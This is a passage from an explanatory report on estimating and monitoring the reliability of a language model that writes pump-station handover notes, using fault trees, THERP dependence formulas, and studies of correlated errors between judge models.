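*Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) denies that the earlier work set a fixed numerical limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can do. By 2011, faster computers had made very long tests possible, but this made other doubts more important, including whether the procedure that decides what counts as a failure is reliable. The same applies to language models. A model can write a million notes overnight, but the station has only a few thousand real records, and if errors are as rare as one in 10,000, a judge model's false alarms could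 far outnumber them.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Testing could easily validate the pump station's 99% rate, but 99.9% is close to the highest rate its log could support.

### When a validated rate lapses

A test result applies to one version of the model, with one set of instructions and settings, on one mix of records. Zhao cites a study that found substantial differences between versions of ChatGPT only a few months apart. An assessor who uses a model through an online service should therefore fix the version if the provider allows it. Different changes make different parts of the result out of date:

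| Change | What it affects | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version, instructions or settings | how often the model gets a given record wrong | repeat the test, with new records if anyone used the old ones to adjust the instructions |
| Different mix of shifts | how much each type of record counts | recalculate from the old results, and test any new type of record |
| New coding sheet or scorer | which notes count as wrong | score the old notes again |

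Recalculating the estimate for a new mix of shifts takes minutes. For example, as the pump station ages, shifts with several alarms or an empty field might rise from 4% to 10% of the total while quiet shifts become rarer. Using the error rates from the 1,000-note test, the estimated error rate in use would rise from 0.7% to 1.2%, and the same model would no longer meet the target.

A correction to the model's instructions requires a new test, even if it looks harmless. If the model dropped the word "not" from one test note and a developer adds a rule against this, the assessor can't cross off that error and keep the other results, because the new rule might cause a different error. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that only a long period without failures can show that a software repair has not introduced a new fault.

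Between full tests, the assessor can monitor live notes by having a scorer compare, say, 25 randomly chosen notes a month with their records. If nothing has changed since the acceptance test, these results can be combined with the test results. For example, if the test found one error in 473 notes and the next year's 300 sampled notes are all correct, the total is one error in 773, and the upper limit on the error rate falls from 1% to about 0.6%. Reports from the incoming shift are also useful, but they can't replace the random sample, because the shift won't notice every error.

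Monitoring also has to detect when the model gets worse, and 25 notes a month are enough to detect only large changes:

| True error rate | Chance of at least one error in a month's 25 notes | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2% | 40% | 9% |
| 5% | 72% | 36% |

If a single error triggered a full retest, a model with an error rate of 0.5%, half of what the target allows, would be retested at least once in 78% of years. Requiring two errors in the same month would reduce this to about 8% of years, but a model whose error rate had risen to 5% could easily go undetected for two or three months. Zhao notes that rules for continuous monitoring have to account for such repeated decisions.

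The station can shorten the delay by running its exact-matching program on every live note. If the share of notes the program flags suddenly doubles, something has probably changed in the model or the records, and the assessor can check a larger sample straight away.

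## How is the rate combined with the reliabilities of other components?

A handover can fail even when the model's note is perfect, because the gauge may be wrong or the incoming shift may misread a figure. To estimate how often the whole handover works, the assessor needs a reliability for each link. These four are assumptions:

| Link | It works if | Reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor link | the right readings reach the program | 0.998 |
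| Rule program | the record contains the right facts | 0.999 |
| Language model | the note has no material error | 0.99 |
| Reader | the incoming shift takes in a correct note correctly | 0.98 |

The links are in *series*, meaning that the handover fails if any one of them fails. If they fail independently, the assessor multiplies their reliabilities:

*0.998 × 0.999 × 0.99 × 0.98 = 0.967*

About 3.3% of handovers, or 36 of the station's 1,095 a year, would go wrong somewhere. If the model's true reliability is 0.95, the product falls to 0.928 and failed handovers rise to 79 a year.

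Components in *parallel* do the same job, so the job fails only if all of them fail. The assessor therefore multiplies their failure probabilities. If the pump had two gauges that each read wrongly 0.2% of the time, both would be wrong 0.0004% of the time. The second gauge helps only if the program can tell which of two conflicting readings is right.

### A fault tree for the handover

Most real systems mix series and parallel parts, and engineers use a *fault tree* to keep track of them. The tree starts from an unwanted "top event" and works down to its possible causes. An OR gate means any one cause is enough, and an AND gate means all of them have to occur. The first large-scale use of the method was a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

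This tree for the handover adds a checker, a second program or model that reads each note before the shift does:

- **The incoming shift acts on a wrong or missing fact** (OR)
  - A wrong reading reaches the program: 0.002
  - The program records a wrong fact: 0.001
  - A faulty note reaches the shift (AND)
    - The model makes a material error: 0.01
    - The checker misses it: 0.1
  - The shift misreads a correct note: 0.02

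If the failures are independent, an AND gate multiplies the probabilities of the events below it, so a faulty note reaches the shift 0.1% of the time. An OR gate gives *1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…*, which is close to the sum of the probabilities when they are small. The top event here has a probability of 2.4%.

The figures can be multiplied only if they all refer to a single handover, so a model's error rate per fact can't go into the tree. A gauge that goes wrong once in ten years and stays wrong for a week is wrong at 0.2% of handovers, which matches the 0.998 in the table, but each failure produces 21 bad notes in a row. If the note depends on three such sensors, the sensor link's reliability is 0.994.

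Each figure should also be the chance that a link works *given that the earlier links worked*. The model's test meets this condition, because scorers compare the note with the record. But the assessor must measure the model before the checker acts. Otherwise the model's figure already includes the checker's help, and the assessor counts that help twice in the tree.

### Which component matters most?

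| Link | Failure probability | Share of the total | Failed handovers if this link were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor link | 0.2% | 6% | 3.1% |
| Rule program | 0.1% | 3% | 3.2% |
| Language model | 1% | 30% | 2.3% |
| Reader | 2% | 61% | 1.3% |

In the original chain without a checker, the reader causes most failed handovers. Halving the reader's errors would cut the failure rate from 3.3% to 2.3%, a slightly larger reduction than cutting the model's errors tenfold would achieve. But if the model's reliability is actually 0.95, the model causes 68% of failures. The station could therefore easily spend its money on the wrong link if it relied on an assumed figure for the model's reliability.

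The same arithmetic can set a target for the model. The other three links have a combined reliability of 0.977, so even a perfect model could not bring the handover's reliability to 98%. If the station needed 97%, the model would have to reach about 99.3%, slightly more than the assessor's 99%.

An average also overstates reliability on the worst nights. In the example of the 1,000-note test, 8 of the 100 notes from shifts with several alarms or an empty field had a material error. The model's reliability on such a night is therefore 0.92, and the chain's is about 0.90, assuming the readers do as well as usual when they are busiest.

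### Using ranges

Nobody knows any of these reliabilities to three decimal places. The simplest remedy is to multiply all the low ends and then all the high ends:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor link | 0.997 | 0.999 |
| Rule program | 0.9985 | 0.9995 |
| Language model, untested | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Reader | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Whole handover | 0.898 | 0.984 |

Between 1.6% and 10.2% of handovers would fail. All four links are unlikely to be at their worst at once, so engineers often use a *Monte Carlo simulation*, in which a program draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values, and repeats this thousands of times. If every value in a range is equally likely, 90% of the simulated failure rates lie between about 3% and 9%.

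Testing the model narrows the range a lot. In the 1,000-note example, the model's error rate was roughly 0.3% to 1.1%, which gives a range of 1.4% to 6.5% for the whole handover. Knowing that the model's error rate was exactly 0.7% would only narrow this to between 1.8% and 6.1%. Most of the remaining uncertainty is about the reader, so the next test should be of people reading notes.

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, when there are too few data for a narrow range. With the other links at their original values, a model error rate between 0.1% and 1% means that 2.4% to 3.3% of handovers fail, and a rate between 1% and 10% means that 3.3% to 12.1% fail. Even with a band that wide, the assessor can tell whether the model is worth worrying about.

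### Errors that the checker shares

The fault tree assumed that the checker catches 90% of the model's errors whatever they are, which turns 1% into 0.1%. But some errors may deceive both. An empty alarm field could lead the model to write "No alarms overnight" and lead the checker to agree. If 30% of the model's errors are of this kind, the calculation changes:

- Shared errors all get through: 30% of 1% is 0.3%.
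- The checker misses a tenth of the others: 10% of 0.7% is 0.07%.

The total is 0.37%, almost four times the result assuming independence, and the checker catches only 63% of errors. If the assessor had measured the checker's sensitivity on this model's own errors, they would have found 63% and needed no correction. The 90% might come from planted errors, which are often easier for checkers to catch.

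Engineers call this a *common-cause failure*, meaning that two or more components fail for the same reason. It makes spare parts much less useful. If 10% of each gauge's failures come from a cause that affects both, such as a blocked pipe leading to them, both gauges are wrong about 0.02% of the time. That is roughly fifty times as often as if their failures were independent.

Dependence between failures has little effect on the overall failure rate when components are in series. However the failures are related, the original chain's failure probability must lie between the largest of its four components' failure probabilities, 2%, and their sum, 3.3%. Dependence matters much more for a model and its checker. If the model errs in 1% of notes and we know only how often the checker accepts faulty text in general, the share of all notes that are faulty and get through could be anything from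 0% to 1%.

### THERP and its dependence formulas

Nuclear engineers face the same problem when one operator checks another's work. They use *human reliability analysis* to estimate how often people make mistakes, then enter the results into fault trees. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)*, a course for the US nuclear regulator, Kelly and Boring (2009) list communication errors in 35% of the reports from 40 incident inspection teams. One widely used method is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out in the *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis*.

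THERP starts from *nominal* probabilities, which the analyst adjusts for conditions such as stress. The 1983 edition of the handbook gives 0.003 for misreading a dial, 0.001 for misreading a short digital display, and 0.001 per character for writing down a value of more than three characters. At 0.001 to 0.003 per fact, a reader would make an error in 1% to 3% of notes that contain ten facts. The 2% assumed for the reader is therefore plausible, although reading a note differs from reading an instrument.

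THERP has five levels of dependence between two tasks. These formulas give the chance that the second task fails once the first has failed, where *k* is the chance that the second task fails on its own. The last two columns apply the formulas to the checker, with *k* = 0.1.

| Dependence | Formula | Checker misses | Faulty notes that reach the shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | *k* | 10% | 0.10% |
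| Low | *(1 + 19k)/20* | 14.5% | 0.15% |
| Moderate | *(1 + 6k)/7* | 23% | 0.23% |
| High | *(1 + k)/2* | 55% | 0.55% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 1.00% |

All five formulas have the form *a + (1 − a) · k*, where *a* is the degree of dependence: 0, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. Setting *a* to 30% gives the 37% of errors that got past the checker above. The share of errors missed never falls below *a*, however good the checker is, so under low dependence even a checker with *k* = 0.001 misses about 5% of the model's errors.

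Much therefore depends on *a*, and the standard values have little behind them. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that the values never had a documented technical basis. The handbook itself asked for revisions as data became available, but analysts have used the values unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park worked out how to estimate *a* from an experiment. If the first task failed *w* times, and the second also failed in *m* of those cases, then

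*a = (m − w · k) / (w · (1 − k))*

A test of this with students running a simulated nuclear plant gave values between 20% and 100% for eight pairs of actions. Each value is based on only one or two double failures among 12 to 16 students. Every pair in the table had at least one double failure, so the values may be too high for actions in general.

If the model at the pump station makes 26 material errors and the checker misses 10 of them, but misses only 10% of planted errors, the formula gives an *a* of about 32%. With so few errors, the true value could be from roughly 10% to 55%.

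### Do models make the same mistakes?

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (Samani and Atkeson, 2026) recounts an early test in which GPT-4 both wrote plans for rearranging blocks and judged whether plans were valid. As a judge, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 invalid plans and rejected one of 55 valid ones, so it would have stopped only seven invalid plans. A conventional program that tested plans against the rules was far more useful. When it sent invalid plans back for revision, the number of valid plans rose from 40 to 88 out of 100.

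GPT-4 is now an old model, and the test doesn't prove that it overlooked the same kinds of error as a writer and as a judge. It might have missed just as many errors in another model's plans. The 45 plans had also been through a round of self-correction, which probably removed errors that GPT-4 could recognise.

Using several different models helps less than one would expect. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it, or did neither. The correct answer for each of the 1,000 pairs was the majority view of 100 people.

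| | Measured | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that all nine models got wrong | 51 | fewer than 1 |
| Accuracy when all nine agreed | 90.9% | 99.99% |
| Accuracy of the majority vote | 72.0% | about 94% |

The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By the formula used earlier for facts in one note, nine such judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges would not raise this above 2.6. The best single model scored 71.8%, practically the same as the whole panel.

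People disagreed strongly on a third of the pairs, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. A pump record is much clearer, so judges should make fewer mistakes on it, but the mistakes they still make may not be independent.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, even when different companies made them. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly known connection between them, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Multiple-choice questions exaggerate such agreement somewhat because they offer only a few wrong answers. But in *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), where each question had nine wrong answers, all 37 models gave the same wrong answer to one question, and 36 of the 37 did so on six others.

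Pairing a judge model with exact matching avoids much of this problem, but both methods still rely on the same record. If a field in that record is ambiguous, the person who wrote the matching rule may have misread it in the same way as the models.

### A proof that repetition works, and its assumption

In January 2026, Rautenberg and Schippkus published *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs*, a proof that repetition and judging can make errors as rare as one likes. It covers tasks with a fixed input and a definite right answer. The procedure has four steps:

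1. Run the model *N* times on the same input, each time in a fresh session.
2. Have a judge model accept or reject each answer.
3. Have the judge vote *K* more times on each accepted answer, and keep those that win a majority.
4. Pick one of the remaining answers at random.

If each run is right with probability *p*, the chance that all *N* are wrong is *(1 − p)^N*. The chance that the final answer is wrong is

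*(1 − p) · b · B / [p · g · G + (1 − p) · b · B]*

*g* and *b* are the chances that the judge accepts a right and a wrong answer in step 2, and *G* and *B* are the chances that a right and a wrong answer win the vote in step 3. As long as *b* is below one half, *B* shrinks exponentially as *K* grows. If the model is 99% reliable, the judge accepts 97% of correct notes and 20% of faulty ones, and five further votes are taken, about one note in 8,300 would be faulty.

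The mathematics is right, but it assumes independence, as Rautenberg and Schippkus state. For a single record, separate runs at a temperature above zero are independent random draws, but *p* varies from record to record. If the model had a 1% chance of error on every record, ten runs would almost never all be wrong, but if it always fails on the same 1% of records, ten runs leave the error rate at 1%. In the test by Kelly and colleagues, GPT-6.2 Astra mostly failed on the same prompts each time.

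The judge's votes are even less likely to be independent, since they come from the same model reading the same note. Voting also makes the judge accept more wrong answers if it already accepts more than half of them. A judge that accepts 84% of invalid plans, as GPT-4 did, would accept about 97% of them by a majority of five, even if its votes were independent.

The experiments in the paper don't settle this. A small model, Qwen3-4B, had to find a particular word in a short text, and the "judge" was a program that reversed the correct verdict at random a quarter of the time. Its mistakes were independent by design, so the close match between the results and the formulas isn't evidence about real judges. An assessor could run the procedure on records the model is known to get wrong and count how many faulty notes still pass.

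### The reader as a check

Many designs rely on a person to catch what the software misses. Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, found that a faulty summary can damage the memory a person would need to catch the error. Participants watched a video of a car hitting a pedestrian and later read either an accurate or a misleading AI-generated summary of it. The misleading version changed the stop sign at the junction to a yield sign, or the reverse.

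Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports that 331 participants read the summary 24 to 48 hours after the video. Those given an accurate summary remembered the sign correctly in 83.6% of cases, and those given a misleading one in 44.8%, which is worse than guessing between the two signs. Telling participants that an AI had written the summary made no difference.

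People were wrong 16.4% of the time after a correct summary and 55.2% of the time after a faulty one. In THERP's terms, this makes *a* about 46%, close to "high" dependence. This may be an overestimate, because the correct summary probably refreshed some memories. People who read no summary would have been a fairer comparison.

According to SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026), the researchers added the wrong sign to the misleading summaries themselves. The experiment therefore measures how such an error affects readers, not how often models make it. The researchers also had ChatGPT and Gemini summarise the videos, and 19 of 20 summaries left out the collision. That is a failure to interpret video, so it does not show how well models restate a written record.

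The finding applies to the outgoing operator at the pump station who approves the note from memory. An operator who saw at midnight that P-205 was out of action may become unsure after reading that it is ready. The assessor shouldn't treat this approval as an independent check unless the operator writes down the main facts before seeing the note. The doctors in California who assessed drafts about four hours after the visit were in a similar position.

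The incoming shift has no memory of the night that could be distorted, but it can compare the note only with the record and the equipment. Putting the record next to the note would help. *Traceable Text* (2024) linked each passage of an AI-generated summary of a medical record to the corresponding part of the record. These links markedly improved readers' answers where the summary contained hallucinations.

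### Should the assessment contain such a number at all?

Some safety engineers would object to the 0.99 even if the assessor had measured it carefully. IEC 61508, the international standard for the functional safety of electrical and electronic systems, distinguishes random failures from systematic ones. A relay wears out at a rate engineers can measure. A software fault is systematic, because the same input in the same state triggers it every time until someone corrects the program. Under the standard, engineers therefore calculate probabilities for random hardware failures and control software faults mainly by following requirements for designing, writing and testing the program.

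Reliability theorists such as Littlewood and Strigini reply that the inputs are random even if the program isn't. Nobody knows in advance which night's record the model will get wrong, so it makes sense to give it a probability of failure over the inputs it receives in use. A language model also adds randomness when it samples its words. Leaving the model out of the calculation assumes its reliability is 1, which would raise the handover's calculated reliability from 0.967 to 0.977 without any evidence.

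The rate applies to one version of the model and one mix of shifts, and a single overlooked condition can cause the same error night after night. Defenders of the standard's approach can cite these limits as reasons not to use a rate. They are good reasons to validate the rate and repeat the test after a change, but weaker reasons for having no rate, since the model's reliability depends on these conditions whether or not anyone records a number.

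A third group would rather change the design than estimate probabilities. In *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, Gutfraind and Bier (2025) argue that probabilistic assessment is impractical for systems built on language models because nobody can list everything that might go wrong, especially when an attacker is looking for weaknesses. They recommend some of the more than 100 strategies that other fields use without probabilities, such as safety margins, several layers of defence, and designs that switch to a safe state when something unexpected happens. Wisakanto and colleagues object to fault trees for a related reason, since a general-purpose AI system can fail in ways that nobody anticipated when drawing the tree.

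Both objections are much stronger for an open-ended assistant than for the handover note. The note has ten required facts, and the assessor's coding sheet covers the ways each can go wrong. Gutfraind and Bier also accept that people can estimate frequencies once they have enough data, and the station has three years of records.

For the handover note, the most useful design measure is to insert critical values by template. The model writes "The discharge pressure on [tag] was [pressure]", and a program replaces the brackets with values from the record. The model then can't turn 8.6 into 6.8 or bar into psi, but it can still put the time of the reading where the deadline belongs, leave out a bracket, or add "so P-205 can take over" after a status that means it can't. A stricter version uses fixed sentences for everything critical and lets the model add only an optional remark. Because this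 note is so regular, a template could produce all of it.

A template can also be wrong, for example by printing the limit in place of the pressure. That error would appear in every note, so checking one test note would reveal it.

Supporters of design measures can fairly say that removing an error is better than knowing how often it occurs, but the station still has to find out which errors remain after it adopts a template. If four fifths of the material errors in the log are in values and statuses that a template would insert, the model's error rate should fall from 1% to about 0.2%, and failed handovers from 3.3% to 2.5%. The template would not change the reader's 2% error rate. If the station could halve that rate with the same effort, it would prevent more failed handovers.

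Samani and Atkeson suggest that estimated reliabilities can guide everyday decisions, such as how often to check the model's work. For errors that matter even when they are rare, they recommend a mechanism that someone has verified independently of the model. Misstating the status of the standby pump at the pump station is such an error, so the program itself should print "P-205 is NOT ready for use" at the top of the note, in words that the model cannot change.
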